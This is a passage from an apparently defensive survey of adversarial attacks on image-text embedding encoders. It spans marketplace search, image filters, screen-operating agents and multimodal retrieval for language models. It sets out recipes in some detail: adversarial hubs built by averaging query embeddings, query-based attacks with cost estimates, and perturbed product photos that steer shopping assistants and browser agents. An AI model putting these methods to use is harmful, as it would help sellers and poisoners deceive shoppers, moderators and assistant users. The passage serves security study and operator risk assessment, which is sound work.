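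Attackers can also download new production encoders. On 30 November 2026, Mistral released the weights and code of Clipstral, under the product name Mistral Multimodal Embed, with an Apache 2.0 licence that allows commercial use. Mistral recommends it for search, classification and finding duplicates. Any product that runs it unchanged is open to white-box attacks. The part that processes still images has 409 million parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

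Wayfair is an intermediate case. Lyu and colleagues write that they started from OpenCLIP-H/14, a public CLIP model, and trained it further on tens of millions of product images. *Seeing Beyond Labels*, a post on Wayfair's technology blog, also names OpenCLIP. Google supplies Vertex AI Vector Search, the service that stores the embeddings and finds the nearest ones, so a report that Wayfair's search uses Google's Vertex AI embeddings is only half right. Wayfair says it is also developing encoders based on newer vision-language models, so the encoder may change.

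Google sells both an encoder and an index under the Vertex AI name, which makes them easy to confuse, but a customer can use one without the other. According to Google Cloud, eBay has tried the index, Vector Search, with embeddings from models that eBay's own engineers develop. Demonstrations can also mislead. Google Cloud's public demo searches 5.8 million Mercari listings with Google's encoder, but Mercari's own image search in Japan uses SigLIP.

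Further training may protect an encoder, but how much is uncertain. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked AudioCLIP, which adds sound to a public CLIP model, with perturbations built on a related CLIP model. The perturbations succeeded in 88% of cases against a partly trained version of AudioCLIP but didn't transfer to the finished version. However, AudioCLIP's training changed the embeddings to accommodate sound, and a retailer that trains on product photographs may change its encoder much less. An operator should therefore measure this protection before relying on it.

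The encoder's architecture also mattered. Perturbations built on a vision transformer version of CLIP always worked on ImageBind, which extends a transformer-based CLIP, but almost never worked on the convolutional models. Perturbations optimised on both kinds of CLIP at once succeeded in 100% of cases on ImageBind and 90% on the partly trained AudioCLIP. An attacker can therefore target both architectures without knowing which one a product uses.

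Pinterest has moved further from public models. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that combines image networks built at Pinterest with public SigLIP text encoders. The company trained it on about 890 million images and about 2.4 billion pairs of related images derived from users' saved collections. An attacker can download the SigLIP text encoders but not Pinterest's image networks or its record of what users save together, so a good surrogate is harder to build. However, the universal patterns that Huang and colleagues computed also worked on encoders they had not used in the computation.

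Other companies rent an encoder from a cloud provider, which keeps the weights secret. But an attacker can usually rent the same encoder, send it as many altered pictures as they can afford, and read the exact embeddings. The company whose product they plan to attack sees none of this traffic. In this respect, a rented encoder is more exposed than one built in-house, where outsiders see only the search results.

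When a supplier calls its encoder "proprietary", a buyer should ask which public model the supplier started from, how much further training it did, and whether other customers can query the encoder.

### What happens on the strength of a match

In ordinary search, a person sees the results and can ignore a scooter among the bicycles, which limits the harm to each shopper. The seller may still achieve his goal of getting shoppers to see his scooter.

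Most large products also process the matches before showing them. Wayfair's system removes duplicates and products that it can't sell in the customer's country or that don't meet other business rules. Removing duplicates would catch an attacker who uploads the same picture many times, but none of these steps checks whether someone has altered a picture.

Pinterest passes its embeddings to other models that rank results. If such a model also uses data on how users have responded to a picture, a misleading embedding may not be enough to keep the picture near the top. New pictures, including an attacker's uploads, have no response history, so the system has to rely more on their content. Beal and colleagues report that Pinterest's new embeddings raised saves of fresh content by 15% and clicks on new advertisements by 8.7%.

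Exposure also depends on whether the system shows a fixed number of results or everything above a similarity threshold. Ente uses a threshold, so an altered photograph that passes it appears in addition to the right ones. In a list limited to ten results, each picture that an attacker promotes into the list pushes another one out.

The risk is greater when software acts on a result before a person checks it. For example, a language model may answer a question from a retrieved page that the user never opens, a filter may publish or block a picture, or an agent may click a button. Google Cloud's *Get multimodal embeddings* page lists image classification and video content moderation among the uses of its embeddings, so the same encoder can be used for a harmless search box in one product and for binding decisions in another.

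### Eight kinds of product

The table applies the three questions to eight kinds of product, assuming that the operator has added no specific defence.

| Product | Who can supply images | Encoder | What happens automatically | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace search | Any seller | Often public or trained further from a public one | The listing appears in buyers' results | High |
| Stock and social image search | Any contributor | From public to in-house | The picture appears in searches and recommendations | Medium to high |
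| Reverse image search | Whoever published the picture that the user looks up, and owners of indexed websites | Usually secret | The user sees wrong matches | Medium |
| Document retrieval for a language model | Anyone whose files enter the collection | Often public | The language model answers from the retrieved page | High with outside files, low with staff files only |
| Private photo library | The owner, and people who share pictures with the owner | Often public | The owner sees a wrong photo or misses one | Low |
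| Image filter | Every uploader | Varies | The system publishes or blocks the picture | High |
| Agent that operates a screen | Anyone whose content appears on the screen | Public or rented | The agent clicks | High |
| Camera or robot that finds named objects | Anyone who can place something in view | Often public | The system sends an alert or the robot moves | Medium for alerts, high for movement |

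A private photo library and a marketplace can run the same public encoder and still differ greatly in exposure. In the library, the same person adds and searches the pictures and has no reason to attack their own search. An outsider would have to get an altered picture into the library, and would gain only one odd result in a stranger's search. On a marketplace, an attacker can upload as many pictures as the rules allow, and each one may bring in sales. The library becomes more exposed if its owner turns on shared albums or saves incoming pictures automatically, though an attacker still gains little.

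Stock and social image collections are as open to uploads as a marketplace. Their ratings vary more because some operators, such as Pinterest, have built their own encoders. Attackers also have different motives. A stock photographer earns money from each sale, while someone spreading a political image may only need people to see it when they search for something else.

With reverse image search, the attacker usually controls the query instead of the gallery. Suppose he publishes an altered photograph of a staged event. A journalist who looks it up may get unrelated pictures instead of the original. No software acts on the result, but the journalist may take the lack of a match as a sign that the photograph is new.

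The exposure of a document retrieval product depends most on who can add files. An assistant that searches only manuals written by staff has few possible attackers. Almost anyone can attack one that indexes customers' emails or public web pages, and a single planted page can affect the answers many users receive. "Attacks on images and documents retrieved for a language model" covers these poisoned documents.

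Attackers have different goals with image filters than with search. They may want the model to miss a match, so that a banned picture gets through, or to report a false match, so that the filter blocks someone else's picture. They also learn from each upload whether the filter accepts or rejects it. A filter is less exposed if it sends doubtful cases to human reviewers and doesn't tell uploaders why it rejected a picture.

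An agent that operates a screen sees other people's content as it works. An attacker can reach it through an advertisement or an image in a message, and altered images can redirect its clicks, as "Attacks on systems that locate objects and buttons" explains. The harm depends on what the agent may do without asking. A redirected click may only open the wrong page, or it may confirm a payment that might be impossible to undo.

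Cameras and robots are harder to attack with small pixel changes, because a printed pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light. Written words are more practical for an attacker. In the *SCAM* photographs, handwritten labels placed next to real objects misled many models. If a camera system only helps its owner search old footage, a mistake wastes the owner's time. Frigate can also fire a trigger when footage matches a chosen image or description, so a missed match means a missed alert.

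### Does a secret encoder protect?

Amazon sells access to an encoder called Titan but doesn't publish its weights. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested whether they could attack it without them. They took 50 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, paired each with a randomly chosen label, and altered the photographs by up to 16/255. An attack succeeded if Titan's embedding of the altered picture was closer to the embedding of the chosen label than to that of any other label. The test measured how well an attacker can make Titan mislabel a picture, and didn't involve a search gallery.

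The researchers tried three approaches:

- They computed perturbations on two public CLIP models and used them on Titan unchanged. This succeeded in 3% of cases.
- They used only queries to Titan. The program made random changes to square areas of the picture and kept those that moved it towards the chosen label and away from the others. This succeeded in 30% of cases, after an average of 20,919 queries.
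- They combined the two, starting from the perturbations computed on CLIP and refining them with queries. This succeeded in 42% of cases, after an average of 18,019 queries.

With only 50 photographs, 42% is 21 successes and 30% is 15, so chance may explain the combined attack's advantage. The low success rate for unchanged perturbations is the best evidence here that keeping the encoder secret helps, at least against an attacker who can't query it.

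The queries were cheap. At $0.00006 per image, the combined attack cost about $1.08 per picture by the researchers' calculation. The true cost was probably higher. They set a limit of 100,000 queries per picture, and if the 58% of attacks that failed had all run to that limit, they alone would have brought the average to 58,000. The reported average must therefore leave out at least some of the cost of failure. If every failed attack does use all 100,000 queries, each success costs

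(0.42 × 18,019 + 0.58 × 100,000) / 0.42 ≈ 156,000 queries

or about $9.40. A seller who hopes to promote an expensive product could still afford that easily.

An attack that changes a picture's label won't necessarily move the picture to the top of a search for that label. In the attack on Titan, the altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.42 to their chosen labels, compared with 0.47 for ordinary photographs and their correct labels, so a typical altered picture would rank below a typical genuine one. But the researchers stopped each attack as soon as the label changed. When they let the same kind of attack run for 100,000 queries on ImageBind, the similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.37, above the 0.29 of ordinary photographs. More queries might therefore also raise a picture's rank in a search system built on Titan.

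Xu and colleagues attacked services without querying them to refine the perturbation. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses a public CLIP model to compute a universal pattern targeted at a chosen text, "hen" in these tests. At each step, the method measures how the pattern shifts a picture's embedding. It favours shifts in the direction from the text embedding of the picture's true label to that of "hen", and discourages shifts towards other labels. Like RAO, it also randomly rotates, moves and resizes the picture and blanks out parts of it.

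Removing the random changes lowered the success rate against one group of ImageNet classifiers from 77.60% to 2.43%. Removing the other labels instead lowered it to 20.41%. The choice of surrogate mattered less. Across seven groups of classifiers, the average success rate was 69.7% with CLIP and 51.5% with SigLIP.

The researchers added the pattern, at a budget of 16/255, to 100 ImageNet photographs and submitted each by hand as a query to four image search services, including those of the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD. For each service, the table compares UnivIntruder with the best of four earlier attacks.

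| Service | UnivIntruder | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 12% |
| Baidu | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 16% |
| JD | 79% | 21% |

UnivIntruder's success rates are based on a loose rule that counted a result as a success if it showed a hen, something that looked like a hen, or something from a similar category. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so a few unaltered pictures might also have met this rule. Under a stricter rule that accepted only hens, the success rate was still above 40% on all four services. All the tests used the same target, so the attack may do better or worse with other targets.

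These results seem to conflict with the 3% on Titan, but in the Titan test each picture had its own random target and the perturbations came from a simpler method. The earlier attacks that Xu and colleagues tried also did poorly on the search services. Much of the protection that secret encoders appeared to give in older tests may therefore have been due to weak attacks.

The altered pictures in this experiment were queries, so the results apply most directly to reverse image search. An altered query only has to be closer to pictures of hens than to other pictures in the gallery, but an altered gallery picture would have to outrank the genuine hens. The 84% figure therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could put 84% of their altered pictures at the top of Baidu's results. Zhang and colleagues studied altered gallery pictures, including in an image search system from Pinecone, and "Attacks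 on image and product search" covers their results.

Xu and colleagues also showed altered pictures to three chat models and asked what was in them. They counted the attack as successful if the answer mentioned a hen, even if it also mentioned the real subject. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 3.5, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o named only the hen in 16% of cases, and in 24% it noticed that the hen was an unnatural layer over the picture. That ability could help a filter detect altered pictures, but all three models are now old.

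Secrecy helps least when the attacker can try many pictures. Suppose each altered picture has only a 3% chance of working, independently of the others. If he uploads 100, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

On a marketplace, an attacker can search for his own listings to find out which one worked. Someone who needs one particular picture to get past a filter doesn't have this advantage, but he can keep altering the picture and trying again.

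Query limits help, but less than the Titan figures suggest. Xu and colleagues used their pattern as the starting point for a query attack on a public image classifier that returned only its chosen label. This cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the pictures needed 12 or fewer, too few for a service to tell the attacker from an ordinary customer.

### The age of the tests and attacks outside the laboratory

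Neither paper gives the dates of its tests. Zhang, Jha and colleagues presented theirs at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, and Xu and colleagues published theirs in October 2025, so the results are at least two years and one year old, respectively. Cloud providers and search companies can replace an encoder without any visible change for users, and the new one may be easier or harder to attack. Xu and colleagues tried the method of Zhang, Jha and colleagues on GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 3, and it failed on both, but they didn't retest Titan. Anyone who relies on one of these services should run a new test before using the published figures to judge its current exposure.

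The attacks in both papers were experiments by researchers, so they don't show how often anyone attacks such products for gain. An operator would also have trouble recognising a real attack. The altered picture looks normal, and its only visible effect is a bad match, which encoders also produce without an attack. A company with no recorded incidents may therefore still have been attacked. Keeping the original uploads and a record of the searches in which each one ranked highly would let it check for attacks later.

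## Attacks on image and product search

Most of the transfer attacks described so far push a correct result down the rankings. A seller usually wants to move his own picture to the top of searches where it doesn't belong. He may want it to rank first for one query, such as "red bicycle", or high for a whole topic, such as outdoor sports, or for nearly every query.

### Most and least retrievable images

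Research on the broadest aim began in 2022 with *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, in which Zhu, Ning and colleagues introduced two kinds of altered picture. A most retrievable image ranks high for many keywords, whether or not they relate to it. A least retrievable image appears only when someone types a secret keyword.

To make a most retrievable image, the attacker picks keywords K₁ to K_N and makes this quantity as large as possible:

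min_i s(x′, K_i)

Here s is again cosine similarity. Each step improves the match with whichever keyword fits worst, so no keyword ends up with a much worse match than the others. In the researchers' example, an advertisement for dog treats fitted to 100 category names appears in searches for a bald eagle or a totem pole.

To make a least retrievable image, the attacker instead lowers the image's similarity to the keyword that fits it best and raises its similarity to a secret keyword. Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to protect privacy. Their example is a photograph of a boy on a skateboard that people can find only by searching for "aq1wert". A seller of banned goods could use the same method to hide a listing from moderators who search for the goods by name, while buyers who know the secret keyword could still find it.

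The researchers had full access to three versions of CLIP and used a perturbation budget just under 8/255. On Flickr30k, with a gallery of 31,000 photographs, they optimized pictures to match 2,000 words common in the captions, and the pictures ranked first for all 2,000. Full captions were harder because the attack had not used them. Against CLIP with a convolutional ResNet-50 encoder, the pictures still ranked first for 87.6% of captions and in the top ten for 97.4%. Against a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, the figures were 40.9% and 70.7%. Least retrievable images never reached the top 50 for ordinary queries but ranked first for their secret keyword at least 97% of the time.

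An image altered to match many texts at once can easily stop working if it is changed again. In a test on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255, most such images made with an ordinary optimiser reached the top ten for all their target categories. JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 0.4%. When the researchers also optimised over noisy and resized copies of each image, the success rate after compression was 60.1%. A shop that recompresses uploads would therefore be less reliable at stopping attackers who take this extra step.

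### Matching a query that users rephrase

Altering a picture to match one query is easier than altering it to match thousands, but the attacker can't choose the words users search with. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture altered to match "A photo of an elephant", which ranks first for that exact query but drops sharply for "A walking elephant".

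A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every query about elephants has an embedding of length 1, with a component of 0.8 in a direction they all share and 0.6 in a direction specific to its wording. Any two of these queries then have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A picture altered to match one wording perfectly scores 1 for that wording but only 0.64 for any other. If a genuine elephant photograph scores 0.75 for every wording, it ranks above the altered picture for every other wording.

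Now suppose the attacker fits the picture to the average of n wordings. Its score for a wording that he never thought of is

0.64 / √(0.64 + 0.36/n)

The score is 0.71 for two wordings, 0.76 for five and 0.78 for ten. With five, the altered picture outranks the genuine one. Each further wording adds less, because the score can't exceed 0.8.

Collisio, an attack that Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, in *Poison once, fool many*, published in December 2025, uses this idea:

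1. The attacker starts from one target query and produces variants of it. He can swap in synonyms from a thesaurus, ask a language model to rephrase the query, or run the query on the live service and have a model caption the pictures that come back.
2. He keeps the variants whose embeddings are closest to the target query, which removes those that have drifted off the subject.
3. He perturbs the picture to raise its total similarity to the target query and all the variants he kept.

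The researchers tested Collisio on 500 cases from Flickr30k. They altered each picture to match one caption of an unrelated photograph, then searched with that photograph's other captions. The budget was 4/255, and the attacker knew the encoder. The table gives the share of searches in which the altered picture came first, then the share in which it reached the top five. Each figure in the last column is the best result among Collisio's variants. BLIP-2 is a later version of BLIP.

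| Search system | Exact query | Other captions, picture fitted to one query | Other captions, Collisio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, cosine | 100% / 100% | 89.2% / 95.8% | 94.0% / 98.4% |
| BLIP-2, cosine | 85.2% / 98.8% | 31.0% / 80.7% | 38.6% / 86.2% |
| BLIP-2, fused score | 38.4% / 93.6% | 4.7% / 71.8% | 4.8% / 76.2% |

Rephrasing a query protects CLIP much less than the elephant example suggests, since a picture fitted to a single caption still came first for 89.2% of the other captions. Rephrasing hinders the attack far more on BLIP-2, which also finds the right photograph more often when there is no attack. Even on BLIP-2, a larger perturbation budget helped the attacker more than extra wordings did. At a budget of 8/255, a picture fitted to one query came first for 49.0% of the other captions, and Collisio raised that to 61.0%.

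The most helpful variants came from captions of the service's own results, which a seller can collect by searching the shop. Rewrites from a language model added less than two percentage points on either CLIP ViT-B/16 or BLIP-2 at the smaller budget.

In the bottom row of the table, the attacker prepares for cosine similarity but the system ranks by a fused score. The altered picture rarely comes first, but it usually stays in the top five, where a shopper would still see it. On COCO, which has a larger gallery, it reached the top five for 37.4% of rephrased queries without Collisio's variants and up to 41.9% with them. An attacker who knew the fused model could also include its score in the calculation, so the low first-place figures apply only to attackers who leave it out.

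Users searching for other subjects would notice little difference. With one Collisio picture in the Flickr30k gallery, R@1 for those searches fell from 61.1% to 58.3% on CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 85.1% to 85.0% on BLIP-2. An operator who watches only overall search quality would probably miss the attack.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed the Proxy Targeted Attack for an attacker who knows only roughly what people will type. It makes this quantity as small as possible:

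1 − (average similarity to sample texts) + α × (average distance to sample pictures)

The texts are a few dozen guesses at the query, and the pictures are ordinary ones related to the same subject. Keeping the altered picture's embedding close to those of the ordinary pictures makes it harder for software that looks for unusual embeddings to detect. The weight α sets how much of the match with the texts the attacker gives up for this.

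On COCO, at 8/255 and with access to the encoder, pictures fitted to a single text ranked first for 20.3% of unseen queries on ImageBind, compared with 71.3% for pictures made with the new attack. The new attack raised the rate from 29.4% to 87.1% on LanguageBind, another encoder that handles several kinds of media, and from 9.6% to 30.7% on a third, One-PEACE. These gains are much larger than Collisio's, but the encoders differ. Collisio's test queries also all described the same photograph as the target query, so they probably resembled that query more closely.

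A seller with many listings can also make the search engine less accurate overall. Adding one picture altered with the Proxy Targeted Attack for every hundred in the COCO gallery lowered R@1 across all queries from 41.0% to 20.0% on ImageBind and from 39.6% to 12.3% on LanguageBind. One-PEACE fell less, from 37.5% to 32.8%. SGA, which only moves pictures away from their own captions, had a smaller effect on ImageBind, lowering R@1 to 36.9% with ten times as many altered pictures.

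### Making an adversarial hub

A hub is a gallery item that ranks high for many queries it has nothing to do with. Some hubs arise by chance, because in embeddings with many numbers a few points happen to lie close to a great many others. Zhang and colleagues made them on purpose:

1. The attacker collects sample queries of the kind that users type. The researchers used 100.
2. He runs them through the text encoder, scales each embedding to length 1 and averages them. Call the average c.
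3. He picks any picture, such as an advertisement, and uses projected gradient descent to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and c. The researchers took 1,000 steps with a budget of 16/255.
4. He uploads the result.

The average is a good target because of a simple identity. If the picture's embedding v also has length 1, its mean similarity to the sample queries is

v · c = ‖c‖ cos(v, c)

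The length ‖c‖ is fixed once the attacker has chosen the queries, so raising cos(v, c) raises the mean similarity to all of them. Adding more queries does not slow down each step.

Published figures for ImageBind show why this is enough to beat right answers:

| What is compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random image and the texts | 0.014 |
| A random text and the other texts | 0.219 |
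| An image and its true captions | 0.311 |
| An adversarial hub and the text queries | 0.392 |
| The average of the queries and the individual queries | 0.454 |

The last row shows the highest possible mean similarity to the queries, since no embedding can score higher than the queries' own average. The hub scores 0.392, which is 86% of the 0.454 maximum. A right answer typically scores 0.311, which is 0.081 below the hub's average.

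Correct images score so low because ImageBind places images and texts in largely separate regions of its embedding space. Texts are closer to one another than to a random image, and even a correct image is some distance from its caption. This gap does no harm in normal use because it affects every image in the gallery equally. The hub scores higher because its embedding has been shifted most of the way across the gap toward the texts.

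These are averages, so a correct result that matches the query unusually well can still rank first. On COCO, with 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions as queries, one hub ranked first for 21,136 captions. The strongest naturally occurring hub ranked first for 102. Across 100 separately made hubs, the average hub ranked first for 85.1% of queries and in the top ten for 99.0%. With a budget of 8/255, the figures were still 62.8% and 96.4%, while budgets above 16/255 added little.

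The harm to users depends on how many results they see. The hub cut the share of searches in which the right photograph came first (R@1) from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share in which it appeared in the top ten (R@10) fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub takes up just one place in the list. A shopper who sees ten results gets one irrelevant advertisement, but software that uses only the first result gets the wrong picture about 89% of the time.

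### Hubs for a word or a topic

Users and software such as *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (see "Screening uploads, queries and the index") can easily notice a picture that appears in nearly every search. A seller also gains little from reaching shoppers who want something else entirely. Zhang and colleagues therefore made narrower hubs on ImageBind by changing only which queries they averaged.

Each of the 100 hubs of the first kind is the average of all the COCO captions that contain a particular word for a visible thing. These hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with their word and in the top ten for 61.7%. They appeared in the top ten for only 0.7% of captions overall, so they would be hard to find by chance.

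For the second kind of hub, the researchers sorted the 25,000 captions by meaning into 1,000 groups, so "mountain climbing" and "camping under the stars" might share a group. Hubs fitted to one group ranked first for 100% of its captions. They also ranked first for 8.6% of all captions, which makes them easier to notice than the word hubs.

The difference follows from the identity above. Captions that share a word may describe different scenes, so their embeddings point in different directions and their average is short. No picture can then be very close to all of them. Captions with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so their average is longer and a single picture can be closer to all of them.

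The 100% figure probably overstates how well a topic hub would do with new queries on its subject, because the researchers appear to have tested each hub on the same captions they used to make it. The universal hubs faced a harder test, since they were made from 100 sample queries and tested on 25,000. The Proxy Targeted Attack gives a better indication of success with new queries because it kept its sample texts and test queries separate. It ranked first for 71.3% of test queries on ImageBind at half the budget.

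### Attackers without the weights

All the hub results so far assume the attacker has the encoder. Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks without it. The transfer test used three of their four encoders as surrogates to attack the fourth. The query test used up to 100,000 queries to the target to move each picture towards the average. The table shows how often the hub ranked first on COCO. Both CLIP models come from OpenCLIP, an open collection of CLIP-type encoders.

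| Target encoder | Full access | Transfer from the other three | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The two high transfer figures come from closely related encoders. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of the CLIP vision transformer it extends, so an attacker with either model has a near copy of the other's image encoder. Attacks built on a public encoder should transfer similarly well to a product that runs that encoder with small additions.

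On the other two targets, transferred hubs almost never ranked first. Their median positions, about 600 and 760 out of 5,000, were better than chance but too low to help a seller. Both targets have convolutional image encoders, as did one of the three surrogates in each case, so a similar architecture was not enough to make the hubs transfer. Hubs seem to transfer less easily than attacks that only have to displace a correct result, because a hub has to outrank every other image in the gallery on the target model.

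A stronger method might narrow the gap. The researchers added up the loss over the surrogates without the random cropping and resizing that helped RAO, and their tests predate X-Transfer's large surrogate pools.

The query attack needs no surrogate, but it needs an interface that returns embeddings or exact similarity scores. Its pictures rarely ranked first, but they reached the top ten for about 15% of searches on the two transformer encoders and 23% on the others, which may be enough for someone who wants an advertisement seen. Targeting searches on a single subject is easier. With 20,000 queries to the model per picture and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the Proxy Targeted Attack's pictures ranked first on ImageBind for 41.8% of unseen searches on the chosen subject, compared with 11.6% for a picture fitted to one text.

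The attacker also has to guess what people will type. Zhang and colleagues made hubs from the captions of a video collection, which describe everyday scenes similar to those in COCO, and these hubs ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions. The figure fell to 10.6% for hubs made from descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for hubs made from text about bird species. Shoppers type short phrases rather than whole sentences like COCO captions, so a hub made from those captions might rank poorly in a real shop. A seller could get better samples from the search suggestions that many shops show as people type.

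### Searching with a picture

Hubs are weaker when the query is an image, because the query and its genuine matches then lie in the same region of the embedding space, and moving a hub from one region to another no longer gives it an advantage. When the attacker had full access to the CLIP vision transformer, hubs ranked first for only 4.1% of image queries, though they reached the top ten for 90.7%.

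Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of search on an example application from Pinecone, which sells an embedding database. The application uses Pinecone's own variant of CLIP, but the researchers made their hubs with a public variant. The transferred hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

That is slightly better than the 4.1% they got with full access to the public encoder, probably because Pinecone's application was less accurate to begin with. It ranked a correct result first for 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for the public encoder, so the hub had weaker matches to outrank.

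The gallery in both tests held only 200 photographs of birds, one for each species. A picture ranked at random would reach the top five for 2.5% of queries. The hubs did so about 13 times as often, which shows that the attack carries over to an encoder the attacker hasn't seen. The tests don't establish whether a hub would reach the top five in a catalogue of millions. The result also concerns only one example application, and Pinecone's customers can choose other encoders.

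### Product ranking by vision-language models

Shops and shopping assistants increasingly use vision-language models to choose from or rank a shortlist of products. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked this step in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a query and ten Amazon products, each with a picture and a description, and it wrote out a ranking. The attacker controlled one product and could perturb its picture and add fluent text to its description. The method alternated between optimising the picture and optimising the text. It set no fixed limit on pixel changes but penalised large or abrupt ones, especially on the product itself.

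| Change to the listing | Average rise in a list of ten |
|---|---|
| Ordinary polishing of text and picture by commercial AI models | 0.30 places |
| Optimised text only | 0.73 places |
| Perturbed picture only | 1.30 places |
| Both | 2.25 places |

The largest possible average rise was 4.5 places, because each product took a turn as the attacker's, including those already at the top. Changing the picture alone achieved 29% of that, and changing both picture and text achieved half, or about 2.25 places. The separate rises add up to 2.03 places, so combining the changes added little, although Du and colleagues stress that picture and text reinforce each other. The picture did more than the text, which is more useful for an operator to know because checks for manipulated descriptions would miss a changed picture.

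This white-box attack was computed and tested on the same model, against the same nine rival products. A real seller would have to use a surrogate model, and the rivals on the shortlist would change from search to search. The altered product also started on the shortlist, and getting onto it is often the harder part in a large shop.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial assistants without access to their weights. Using several public CLIP models as surrogates, they altered a product's picture so that its embedding moved towards that of a more desirable product. All the models they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock when shown it beside a $50 watch. After the researchers altered the $50 watch's picture to move its embedding towards a Rolex's, all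 the models recommended the $50 watch instead.

In a more realistic test, the researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch altered to match an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others.

The same method can harm a competitor. All six models that the researchers tested preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung, but most switched when the Apple Watch's picture carried a perturbation of just 4/255 towards a toy. A seller normally can't edit a rival's picture, but some shops merge several sellers' listings into one catalogue entry and let a model pick the main photograph. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing such risks, examines a case like this, in which a seller can upload different versions and see which one the shop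 selects. An altered photograph could then also represent a rival who sells the same product.

The researchers tested commercial assistants on a few product pairs that they chose by hand, so the results show that the attack can work but not how often. Prominent text on a product makes the attack harder. For medicine boxes, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues had to raise the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 32/255, and even then the models often read out the original label. The perturbations can leave visible traces in large pictures. An assistant's explanation of its choice may also reveal the attack, as when Grok praised a pair of worn, unbranded shoes as Air Jordans.

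*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) compared many target texts for altering a product's thumbnail. The best results came from general texts, which moved the picture towards "Best" plus the product category and away from "Skip this". A seller could therefore reuse the same target for everything in a category, without having to imitate a particular brand.

Visible edits can influence a model too. *Visual Persuasion* studies this by using an image generator to change the lighting, background or composition of product photographs and recording which version a model chooses. A shop can't reasonably forbid better lighting, so its rules have to distinguish ordinary presentation from images that make a model misidentify the product.

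### From the laboratory to a large shop

Like Pinterest, large shops don't rank by image similarity alone, so a high rank is harder to get there than in most of these experiments. *MMRM* (Chen, Chen and Sheng, 2026) describes JD's product search, which feeds embeddings of product pictures and text into a ranking model that also uses each shopper's history. An altered picture would change some of the model's inputs but not that history.

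Taobao's image search also checks details. *From Visual Similarity to Exact Match* (2026) describes a model that infers the attributes that identify a product and compares them with those visible in the shopper's photograph. In human ratings, this raised the share of first results that were exact matches by 5.54 percentage points. An attacker would have to get these attributes right as well as the overall resemblance. Although Taobao trains the model on records of past searches, the model infers a listing's attributes from the product's own content alone. The seller supplies that content, so he may be able to mislead this check too.

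## Attacks on images and documents retrieved for a language model

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection for material related to the question and a language model answers using the best results. In multimodal RAG, the collection includes photographs or images of document pages, and the language model can read them.

### Two conditions for a false answer

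An attacker who plants an image in the collection needs two things to happen. The system must retrieve the image, and the model must then give the answer the attacker wants. Suppose the system retrieves 80% of the poisoned images, and the model gives the attacker's answer for 70% of poisoned images when it sees them. The attack as a whole then succeeds in

0.80 × 0.70 = 56%

of cases, provided the two rates are independent, meaning that images which rank well are neither better nor worse than the others at misleading the model. Without independence, the same two rates allow anything from 50% to 70%.

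An attack's overall success rate can be very close to the rate at which the search model retrieves the poisoned images multiplied by the rate at which the language model gives the attacker's answer. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted images in collections of 30,000 photographs. GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 70.1% of the poisoned images, and the best of three search models retrieved 84.05% of them from one collection. The product of these rates is 58.9%, and the highest success rate the team measured for GPT-5.4 with any of the three search models on that collection was 58.49%. Reporting only one of the two rates therefore makes an attack look more dangerous than it is.

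### How the system finds an image

In caption-based retrieval, a vision-language model writes a caption for each new image, and the system compares the question's embedding with the caption's. An attacker's pixel changes affect the ranking only if they change the caption. In shared-embedding retrieval, the system compares the question's embedding directly with the image's, as CLIP does, so a perturbation can move the image up the ranking without visibly changing its content. Some systems add the image and caption embeddings.

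Many document assistants search page images with models such as ColPali, which store one embedding, or vector, for each small patch of the page. The score of a page is

S = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

where q_i is the vector for the i-th piece of the question, roughly a word, and d_j is the vector for the j-th patch. For the question "2025 revenue", if the best patch for "2025" scores 0.9 and the best for "revenue" scores 0.7, the page scores 1.6. An adversarial hub is harder to make here, because the page needs a patch that matches well for each word in almost any question.

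### Pictures with false captions

In many collections, whoever adds an image can also write its caption. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan et al., 2025) used this to plant false answers to specific questions. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the colour of a singer's dress at an event was black. GPT-4 wrote a caption describing a white dress, and an image generator made a matching picture. Creating the caption and picture requires no access to the system under attack.

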